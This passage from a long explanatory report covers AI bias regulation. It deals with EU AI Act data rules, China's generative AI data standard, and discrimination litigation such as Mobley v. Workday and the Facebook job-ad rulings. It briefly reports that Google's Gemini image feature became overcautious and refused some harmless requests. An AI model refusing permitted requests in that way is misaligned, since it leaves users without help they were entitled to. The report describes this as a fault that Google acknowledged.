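|---|---|---|
| (a) | Design choices | Why the model predicts who was hired, not who later did the job well |
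| (b) | How and where it got the data, and the original purpose of any personal data | People sent in their CVs to apply for a job, not to train a model |
| (c) | Preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and updating | Who entered "hired" or "rejected", and whether anyone checked |
| (d) | Assumptions about what the data measure | That the managers' decisions show who was suited |
| (e) | Whether it has enough suitable data | Whether 200 records are enough |
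| (f) | Possible biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination | Whether men and women with similar CVs got different decisions |
| (g) | Measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases | New labels, or the removal of a feature that reveals sex |
| (h) | Gaps that prevent compliance, and how to fill them | Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed |

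Points (f) and (g) require developers to look for bias and act on it, and point (f) emphasizes feedback loops. Point (d) has attracted less notice but may be just as important. A developer who had to write down "we assume that health spending measures health needs" would have had a good chance of spotting the fault in the health care algorithm.

The third paragraph requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must also suit the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The fourth paragraph requires providers to take account of the place and setting of use. For example, a model trained on applications in Madrid may misread Finnish qualifications.

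The original fifth paragraph let providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and widened it. Under the sixth paragraph, the rules cover only the testing data if developers build a system without training a model. If the firm hand-wrote a rule rejecting anyone with a two-year career break, there would be no training data to examine. The rule might still disadvantage women, and the firm would have to rely on its tests to find out.

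### What the qualifiers concede

The Commission's 2021 draft would have required datasets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", a standard that hardly any large collection of real records could meet. The final text is more realistic, but each requirement it softens leaves a decision to the provider.

The Act requires datasets to be "sufficiently representative", so they need not mirror the population. This is sensible, because underrepresentation mattered little in most of the tests by Ceccon and colleagues. But the Act sets no minimum, so one provider may be satisfied with data on 50 disabled applicants where another would want 500. Datasets may also meet the criteria in combination, so a provider can compensate for a skewed dataset by adding another.

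The phrase "to the best extent possible" allows for some errors and gaps to remain. One reason, given in Recital 67, is that requiring complete data should not stop providers from using techniques that protect privacy. The phrase leaves open whether a provider may also stop checking because further checks would be expensive.

The criteria apply "in view of the intended purpose", which the provider defines in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider with good data on recent graduates but little on older workers could therefore sell its tool for graduate recruitment only. That would be honest and useful if employers kept to the stated use.

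Point (f) covers a stereotype only if the bias is likely to endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law already forbids. Article 10 does not define discrimination, so a provider has to take the definition from equality law. Point (g) then requires "appropriate measures" to mitigate the bias. It does not require the provider to eliminate the bias, and it sets no limit on how much may remain.

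### Applying the article to the hiring firm

The firm in the hiring example builds its model and uses it under its own name, so it would count as the provider under the Act. It would first have to examine its 200 records, for example by comparing the decisions on men and women with similar qualifications and testing how well the other features predict an applicant's sex. It would also have to address the missing evidence about the people its managers turned down.

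Assessors could fill this gap by reviewing a random half of the rejected women's files without knowing the applicants' sex or the managers' decisions. They should find 11 or 12 suited women in the 35 files if the managers missed 23 among the 70 they rejected, but only one or two if the managers missed 3. This assumes that the assessors judge well and do not share the managers' prejudices.

The firm could then have every file reviewed and replace the label "hired" with "suited". In the first case, the corrected data would show 50 suited women and 50 suited men, and the gap would disappear. In the second, the data would show 30 suited women and 50 suited men. Article 10 gives the firm a good reason to correct the labels in both cases, but much less guidance on whether the remaining gap of 20 percentage points in the second case is a bias that the firm must mitigate or an accurate record of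 who has the skills for the job. The firm would have to look to equality law, particularly to whether it can justify the requirements that fewer women meet.

Finally, the firm would have to record where the files came from, what it assumed, how the assessors reviewed the labels, what they found, what it changed and which weaknesses remained. Without this record, a regulator could not tell whether the firm had carefully decided to leave a gap alone or had failed to notice it.

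Before the amendment, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published a non-binding guide to this work, the *Data and data governance guideline* (2025). It uses the example of a system that helps a company decide whom to promote. The company chooses the qualities its data need, defines a check for each, runs the checks, reports the results and corrects the most serious faults first. The sample checks confirm that every employee has a joining date and that nobody left before joining. A manager's unfair performance rating can be complete and consistent with the rest of the file, so it would pass such checks, and a provider that ran only these would miss the most important fault in the hiring example. The guide therefore treats the analysis of bias as a separate task.

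### Providers, deployers and penalties

Most employers buy their software. The vendor is then the provider, which is bound by Article 10, and the employer is the deployer, the body that uses the system. The employer's main duty concerning data is in Article 26(4), which requires it to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. Input data are what the system receives in use, such as new applications. An employer that fed the tool only applications from friends of its current staff might breach this duty even if the vendor's training data were excellent. AESIA expects a deployer that controls its input data to take the same measures as a provider, although Article 26(4) does not mention them.

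Deployers must also follow the system's instructions, monitor it, and tell workers and applicants that they are subject to it. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use, but ordinary private employers do not have to.

An employer can unintentionally become a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a company that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants could take on a provider's full duties.

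Before a system goes on the market, the provider must write technical documentation that covers the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the data. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years. Under Article 74 of the Act, the national authorities that supervise the market can demand full access to the datasets. This partly helps applicants who cannot see the data, because a regulator can examine it on their behalf. However, providers of recruitment tools assess their own compliance before launch, and no outside body has to approve the data. The amendment requires bodies that protect fundamental rights to request the documents through the market authority, although they keep any powers they have under other laws.

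Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching these duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000, even if large employers all over Europe used its tool. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, so a welfare agency may be less exposed to fines than a private lender. The fines do not compensate people harmed by a system.

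### General-purpose models

Article 10 does not apply to general-purpose models as such, including the large language models behind chatbots. AESIA says the article covers some of them, but the article's text refers only to high-risk systems. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained a model, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy on copyright. The documentation must describe any methods they used to detect bias in the data. Developers do not have to meet a particular standard of data quality or correct any bias they find. The Commission can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

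In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to study a hiring tool that a vendor builds on someone else's model. In their scenario, a language model reads CVs, scores applicants and helps to draw up a shortlist, and the vendor does not train the model further. The vendor is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements but may not be able to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The employer then finds it harder to supervise the tool, and the lack of information ultimately affects the applicants.

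Article 25(4) is meant to help by requiring the vendor and the model's developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. But Article 10 leaves unclear whether a vendor that does no training of its own is responsible for the text the model was originally trained on. If it is, it needs evidence about an enormous collection of text that it has probably never seen. If it only has to check its own testing data, the strictest rules don't cover the data that gave the model its associations between jobs and groups.

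### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital law. Legislators adopted them on 8 July 2026, and they came into force on 27 July, according to the Slovenian regulator's page, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The dates that matter for data are now as follows:

| Date | What applies |
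|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Article 53 duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 (newer models are already covered) |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 10 for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 10 for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

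The deadline was extended by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for the regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards and guidance on how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise companies. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also names the missing standards as a cause. The vagueness of Article 10 gives this argument some support, because a company that has to decide alone what "sufficiently representative" means may spend heavily and still get it wrong.

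In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing the core duties and asked legislators to keep any delay short. More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions had already criticized the wider package as a rollback of digital rights. During the delay, people will continue to apply for jobs and loans through systems whose data nobody has been required to examine under Article 10. Equality law still protects them, but discrimination remains hard to prove, a problem Article 10 was meant to ease.

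The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay itself. The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. The European Union explains in recital 39 that this exemption covers further copies of the same model, as long as the first was lawfully on sale in time. A vendor that launches a CV-screening tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged to private employers for years without complying with Article 10. By moving the date, legislators let another 16 months' worth of products qualify. The exemption could even discourage vendors from correcting their data, if retraining a model counts as a significant design change and so makes them meet every high-risk requirement.

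Companies can start early because Article 4a already applies. It lets them use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to look for bias, although Orrick points out that the amendment does not require them to.

### China's numerical limits

China regulates the training data for public chatbots and image generators, which Article 10 does not cover, and its rules include numerical requirements. Its binding Interim Measures of 2023 require providers of generative AI to take steps against discrimination when they select training data and at other stages. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* matches an earlier draft of the technical requirements to the articles of those Measures. The final version, national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English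 translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

The standard lists 31 risks. Nine are kinds of discriminatory content: discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, and a category for anything else. Others include incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image, so the same filters serve both to protect people from abuse and to censor politics. The main tests are these:

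| What the provider tests | Sample | Limit or pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample of no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data for each type | At least 98% acceptable |
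| The model's output | Sample of generated content | At least 90% acceptable |

If a website exceeds the 5% limit, the provider may not use it as a source. The provider must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, with at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, and update it every week. The provider also needs at least 2,000 questions to test the model, including 50 for each kind of discrimination, and a separate set of at least 500 to check that the model does not refuse legitimate questions, including those about gender, age and health.

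These figures are easier to check than "sufficiently representative". The standard allows up to 160 failures in a sample of 4,000 items. If the true failure rate is about 4%, a random sample of that size will usually come within 0.6 percentage points of it, however large the whole collection is. The standard is formally a recommendation, but the authorities use it when they register and evaluate services that can influence public opinion. CSET considers it unclear how far they can enforce the stricter parts, because competition in China's AI industry is fierce and releases are rapid. A companion standard, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers the data in more detail. CSET's translation of a draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, reports that no full public text of the final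 version had been found.

The Chinese tests look for individual bad items, so they can miss a stereotype spread across many harmless sentences. If nearly every sentence about a nurse says "she", each sentence would pass, but a model could still learn the association. A keyword filter may also remove a sentence that condemns a slur along with one that uses it. Article 10 would require providers to examine the dataset as a whole, which would let them find the pattern in the nurse sentences. However, this requirement would cover a company that builds a hiring tool but not one that trains a general chatbot on the same text.

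## The case for judging a system by its results

Article 10 and the Chinese standard concern data, but a flawed dataset harms nobody until someone uses it to make decisions. Advocates of judging results want courts and regulators to start with those decisions, asking whom a system turns away and whether the people responsible can justify the pattern. European and American equality law already works this way. A rejected applicant can bring a claim whether the cause was the training data, the software's settings or a rule written by a manager.

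### Discrimination from clean data

Suppose the hiring firm has had assessors correct every label, so its model learns from accurate judgements of who is suited to the job. The model then gives each of the next 100 men and 100 women a score out of 100, and the firm must decide what minimum score earns an interview.

| Cut-off | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Women's rate divided by men's |
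|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| 80 points | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |

If the firm only has time for 30 interviews, it will choose the higher cut-off, and women will go from being nearly as likely as men to get an interview to being half as likely. The data, the labels and the model are the same in both rows. Whether the higher cut-off is fair depends on whether people who score 80 do the job better than people who score 60. An inspector who examined only the training data could not have foreseen the problem, because the firm chose the cut-off afterwards.

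Employers make many such choices after a vendor has finished with the data, and equality law holds them responsible for the outcome. In *Recruiter of computer?*, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), which oversees Dutch equality law, warns employers that they are answerable when an algorithm discriminates, even by accident. The State Attorneys General add that examining effects can expose well-disguised intentional discrimination.

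### An indirect discrimination claim in the EU

If the model that marks down anyone with a two-year career break rejects a woman, she has to show that this apparently neutral criterion puts women at a particular disadvantage, but not that anyone at the firm meant to exclude women. If 30 of the 100 women and 5 of the 100 men have taken such a break, women are six times as likely to lose points.

Under the EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The firm could dispute the facts, for instance by showing that the break barely changed anyone's score. Otherwise it has to justify the criterion.

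To justify a hiring criterion that counts long career breaks against applicants, a firm needs a legitimate aim, such as hiring people whose skills are up to date. It must also show that the criterion is proportionate, meaning appropriate and necessary for that aim. The criterion is not appropriate if people who return from a break do as well as everyone else. It is not necessary if a short skills test would identify the people with outdated skills and let the others through. The firm could therefore lose a discrimination case even if long breaks are associated with weaker skills on average.

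The applicant could also challenge the model as a whole, using the firm's selection rates of 50% for men and 30% for women. The firm would then have to show that its scores measure suitability for the job. It may be unable to do so, because its records do not show how many suitable women its managers overlooked. Since the burden of proof would be on the firm, this missing evidence would count against it, which gives it a reason to find out how good its rejected applicants were.

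Opaque systems can make the claimant's first step easier. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, employees could not tell how their pay was determined. The EU's Court of Justice held that if women were paid less than men on average, across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the pay system did not discriminate. A lawyer could make the same argument about a scoring model that applicants cannot examine, but she would still need to show a difference in average results between groups.

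### A disparate impact claim in the US

Under Title VII, by contrast, the claimant must identify a particular employment practice and prove that it causes a disparity between groups. This is difficult when a model combines hundreds of features, but since 1991 the statute has allowed her to treat a whole decision process as one practice if she can show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. In the hiring example, she would probably point to the model's scores as the practice and the gap of 20 percentage points as the disparity.

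The employer then has to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It usually does this by comparing applicants' scores with their later job performance. The firm can only make this comparison for the 80 people it hired, so it might show that the scores predict performance among people the managers liked, but it can't show this for the women they turned away.

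Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the firm's needs with less disparity but that the firm refuses to adopt. She might propose training the model on who was suited to the job instead of who was hired. That would close the gap if the managers had missed 23 suited women, but not if they had missed 3, in which case she would need another proposal.

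In the EU, the employer has to prove that a less harmful method would not work, whereas in the US the claimant has to find one that would. Such a method may be easier to find when the employer uses software. Emily Black and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers can usually build several models that are about equally accurate but affect groups differently, and that the law should expect companies to look for the less discriminatory ones. But an applicant cannot search for them herself without the company's data.

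### Facebook's job advertisements

Two European equality bodies have found indirect discrimination in the algorithm that chooses which Facebook users see a job advertisement, and they did so without inspecting its training data.

ProPublica revealed in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers of jobs and housing exclude people by characteristics such as race and gender. Facebook eventually removed that option, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021), but the US housing department then sued, alleging that the delivery algorithm was excluding people without any advertiser requesting it.

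The campaign group Global Witness tested this in 2022 and 2023 by posting advertisements for real jobs in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa and checking who saw them. Ekklesia reported that, across the six countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for mechanics' jobs and women made up 78.6% of the audience for preschool teaching jobs. In the Netherlands, 97% of the people who saw an advertisement for a receptionist were women, and 96% of those who saw one for a mechanic were men, according to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm.

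The number of men and women on Facebook cannot explain figures that lean so far in opposite directions. Interest is a better explanation. A Facebook spokesperson told Global Witness that the system tries to show people the advertisements that will interest them most, and perhaps more men than women want to be mechanics. But the algorithm learns from clicks, as MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains, and women who aren't shown a vacancy cannot show their interest by clicking on it.

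An American experiment weakens the explanation further. In 2021 Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann ran pairs of ads for jobs that required similar qualifications but were held by different proportions of men and women. One pair sought delivery drivers for Domino's, where most drivers were men, and for Instacart, where more were women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a more male audience than the Instacart one. Differences in qualifications could not explain this gap, though differences in interest might.

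In its decision of 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treated the display of vacancies as a service under Dutch equal treatment law and accepted Global Witness's figures as enough to raise a presumption of indirect sex discrimination. Prakken d'Oliveira recounts that Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook's European advertising, then had to rebut the presumption and failed. The Institute held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to neutralise any it found. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta acknowledged that gender data could be part of the algorithm. The decision is not legally binding, but a court hearing the dispute would have to consider it.

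France's equality regulator, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025, after Global Witness and two French women's organisations complained. It recommended that Meta make the display of job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report what it had done. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports that Meta disagreed with the decision and was considering its options. Human Resources Director's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the regulator's finding that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", which sounds more like direct discrimination than indirect. The distinction matters because an employer or platform can justify indirect discrimination but, with few exceptions, not direct discrimination.

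In the United States, Meta had already accepted a standard based on results. To settle a Justice Department case about housing advertisements in 2022, it agreed to build a system that compares the people who see an advertisement with the people eligible to see it. The target for the end of 2023 was to keep the difference in sex makeup between the two groups to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements. An outside reviewer could check whether Meta met that target without knowing why the algorithm had favoured one sex.

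### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test case concerns Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023, after employers that used its platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the allegations in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). Mobley is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression. His CV showed that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, an all-male, historically Black college, so it could reveal his race, sex and approximate age. He once applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

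Workday's obvious defence was that it only sells software, so it had not rejected anyone. In January 2024 Judge Lin dismissed the complaint but let Mobley amend it. The EEOC then filed a brief supporting his argument that a vendor could be liable, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) notes.

On 12 July 2024 the judge let the main claims proceed. Title VII and the corresponding laws on age and disability count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. The judge found Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers gave it part of an employer's traditional job, deciding whom to reject and whom to interview. Mobley alleged that the software did more than mechanically apply the employers' own criteria. It made no difference to the ruling that a program did the work instead of a person.

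The judge supported this reading with a hypothetical in which a vendor designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it do not know. If only employers could be liable, apparently nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination, because the employers had not intended to discriminate.

The judge rejected Mobley's theory that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers, and she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. His disparate-impact claims survived partly because of the number and timing of the rejections and partly because he alleged that Workday had trained its tools on biased data, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish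 that the software discriminates.

Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California then allowed Mobley and four other applicants over forty to pursue the age claim as a collective action, which other people can choose to join (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 16 May 2025). Workday objected that its customers use its tools differently. The judge answered that everyone in the collective shared one central question, whether the recommendation system has a disparate impact on applicants over forty, according to MLex's *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status* (2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) emphasises that members must have applied to an employer that used Workday's AI features to evaluate them. The standard for this preliminary step was low, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit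 to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

In July 2025 the judge extended the collective to applicants whom employers had assessed with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there. The plaintiffs have since asked to represent wider classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex and disability as well as age.

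On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored or ranked the overwhelming majority of these people. Workday describes three features that two companies built and trained on different data, and that each customer turns on and configures for itself. It also argues that the employers' own staff decided whom to reject.

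Workday makes two arguments about the evidence of impact. It says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and offered no opinion on causation. It also says that members of the collective describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The missing ages are a serious problem because nobody can calculate selection rates for older and younger applicants without them. The comparison between employers is weaker than it looks because people tend to join a lawsuit like this after employers have rejected them, so one would expect them to report rejections from both kinds of employer. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants with similar qualifications fared at the same employer. Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.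 Breaking up the collective would leave open whether the software discriminates, and thousands of people would have to take that question to court individually.

### State and city rules

Federal agencies have retreated from disparate-impact enforcement since 2025, leaving more of it to private claimants and the states. Several states now have rules for automated hiring. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes most of them, and California's civil rights regulator has added its own rules.

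| Place | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Existing discrimination law covers automated decisions, and employers must keep the related records for four years | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| Colorado | The 2024 act called for reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Superseded by SB 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026 |
| Illinois | Employers may not use AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect | In force since 1 January 2026 |
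| Connecticut | An employer cannot defend itself by pointing out that it used an automated tool | In force since 1 October 2026, with fuller notice duties from 1 October 2027 |
| New York City | Employers need an annual independent bias audit and must notify candidates | Enforced since 5 July 2023 |

The Illinois law comes closest to judging a tool only by its results, though it also forbids employers to use postal codes as a proxy for a protected attribute. California and Connecticut give employers a reason to test their tools in advance. In California, evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a claim and to the employer's defence. Connecticut's civil rights commission may consider such testing, but a company that has done it can still lose its case.

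Colorado's 2024 act was the first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination, but legislators postponed it and then replaced it before employers had to comply. Descriptions of the 2024 text are therefore an unreliable guide to what Colorado now requires.

New York City requires employers to measure results before any dispute arises. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must publish a summary of an independent audit that compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

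In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law and judged it ineffective, blaming misdirected complaints and superficial reviews of the audits that companies had posted. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies. The city has promised to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

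### Late claims, missing data and narrow audits

The usual complaint about judging a system by its results is that the judgment comes too late. Mobley began applying in 2017, and almost ten years later the parties are still arguing about who may sue together. A claimant who eventually wins a disparate-impact case under Title VII may get back pay, or a court order requiring the employer to change its practice, but she cannot get damages for distress. A developer who had corrected the data in advance might have spared her the rejection.

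Defenders reply that liability also influences companies before any harm occurs. An employer that expects to have to justify its selection rates can test a tool on past applications before using it on anyone. The Dutch dating app Breeze went further in 2023, when it took its own suspicion that its matching algorithm disadvantaged dark-skinned users to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The Institute found the suspicion justified and decided that Breeze had to prevent the discrimination (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*). But few companies report themselves, and one that thinks a successful claim is unlikely has much less reason to test.

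Lack of access to data is therefore the more damaging objection. Global Witness could investigate Facebook because anyone can buy an advertisement and see statistics about its audience, but a rejected job applicant sees only her own result. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that an applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else or on what criteria, although a court may count a complete refusal to disclose information in the applicant's favour. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that a person subject to a fully automated decision can demand an explanation of how the system used her data. The explanation may help her spot a penalty for career breaks, but it will not include the selection rates for men and women.

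American claimants can use discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* reached discovery but, by Workday's account, still have no age data. According to Mills, the applicants in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a case from January 2026, argue under consumer-reporting law that a vendor compiled profiles and scores of them without adequate disclosure. If they win, future applicants may find it easier to learn that a tool scored them.

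Defenders of judging results can answer that regulators, rather than applicants, should demand the figures. The New York audits were meant to provide them, but they are narrow. They do not have to cover age or disability, so a perfect audit could have missed two of Mobley's three grounds. Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to their tools. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, but outsiders could not tell which.

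A broader audit could still measure the wrong thing. The health care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed an audit of selection rates. They also judged the algorithm by its results when they compared patients' health, but to repair it they had to examine the label it was trained to predict.

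## The case against correcting for group differences

An employer that fears a lawsuit over its selection rates can protect itself by making the rates equal across groups. Critics of disparate-impact law object that an employer can often do this only by treating some applicants worse because of their race or sex, which the law exists to prevent. They want the law to guarantee each person equal treatment and to stop pressing anyone to equalize results between groups. This has been US federal policy since April 2025.

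### One rule for everyone

In one version of the hiring example, 50 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women would do the job well. Suppose a model identifies all 80 correctly and the firm has 80 jobs. To select men and women at equal rates, the firm must hire 40 of each, so it turns away ten suited men and hires ten unsuited women. Each of those men would have got the job if he had been a woman. Fewer women may be suited to the job because women had less access to training, but the ten men did not cause that, and the ten women are not necessarily the ones who missed out on training.

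A gap in results is also weak evidence of what caused it. Groups differ in age, schooling, where they live and which jobs they apply for, and chance creates further gaps. A company that runs 20 independent comparisons between groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap (1 − 0.95²⁰) even if it treats everyone identically. The lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel argue that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some protected group. Gail Heriot, a law professor whom they cite, argued in 2020 that disparate impact doctrine therefore makes almost everything an employer does presumptively illegal.

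Correcting for group differences can also make decisions less accurate. In the example, the firm goes from no mistakes to 20 mistakes in 200 decisions. In 2017, Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated from court records in Broward County, Florida, that detaining Black and white defendants at equal rates would raise violent crime by about 9%, compared with detaining the same number of people based only on predicted risk.

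This argument depends on accurate labels, however. If the managers had overlooked 23 suitable women, correcting the labels would both narrow the gap and improve the firm's hiring. Correcting the health care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied likewise directed more help to sicker patients.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. On the test for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). Under the city's rules, all eight vacancies would have gone to white candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact claim, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, 17 white and one Hispanic, sued the city.

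The Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4 in 2009. The majority held that the city had discarded the results because of race, which was disparate treatment. Fear of a lawsuit could excuse this only if the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would lose a disparate-impact case, and the city had no such basis.

Critics of disparate-impact law say New Haven shows how liability pushes employers towards quotas. The city could keep the test results and risk a claim from one group, or discard them and discriminate against another. Defenders can reply that the city misjudged the law, since the court's majority thought the city had a good defence of its test. The Office of Legal Counsel's lawyers answer that even an employer who overreacts to the threat of liability is responding to that threat. But they rely on court cases and legal commentary and offer no data on how often employers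 behave like New Haven, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

The Court did not decide whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional. Justice Antonin Scalia, who joined the majority, wrote separately that it had only postponed that question.

### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced some images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms when users asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943. Requests for America's Founding Fathers produced similar results. On 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

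Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the next day that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring the ability to generate images of people that August, with a newer model.

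Showing a variety of nurses is consistent with a request for "a nurse," which doesn't specify sex or ethnicity. The sex and ethnicity of the Founding Fathers, however, are matters of historical fact. Google applied its remedy for stereotypes to historical requests like this too, and released the product without catching the mistake.

Despite this episode, correction can also improve accuracy. Guilbeault and colleagues found that online images made women look younger, relative to men, than they are in census data, so a developer who corrected that difference would make the pictures more realistic.

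### What the federal government has changed

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), that commits the government to eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He told every agency to give enforcement of this liability low priority, and ordered reviews of pending cases within 45 days and of existing court settlements within 90. He also asked the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose such liability. The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped disparate impact from their civil rights work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

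The order had the most direct effect where only regulations banned discriminatory effects. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, and Justice Department rules had extended it to unintended effects. The department repealed those provisions in December 2025. The Supreme Court had held in 2001 that private individuals could not sue to enforce such rules, so after the repeal, people harmed by unintended effects had little recourse under Title VI in programmes the department funds.

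Credit regulation then changed as well. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule, in force since 21 July 2026, that removes the "effects test" from the regulation on equal credit and restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to reach disadvantaged borrowers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the statute.

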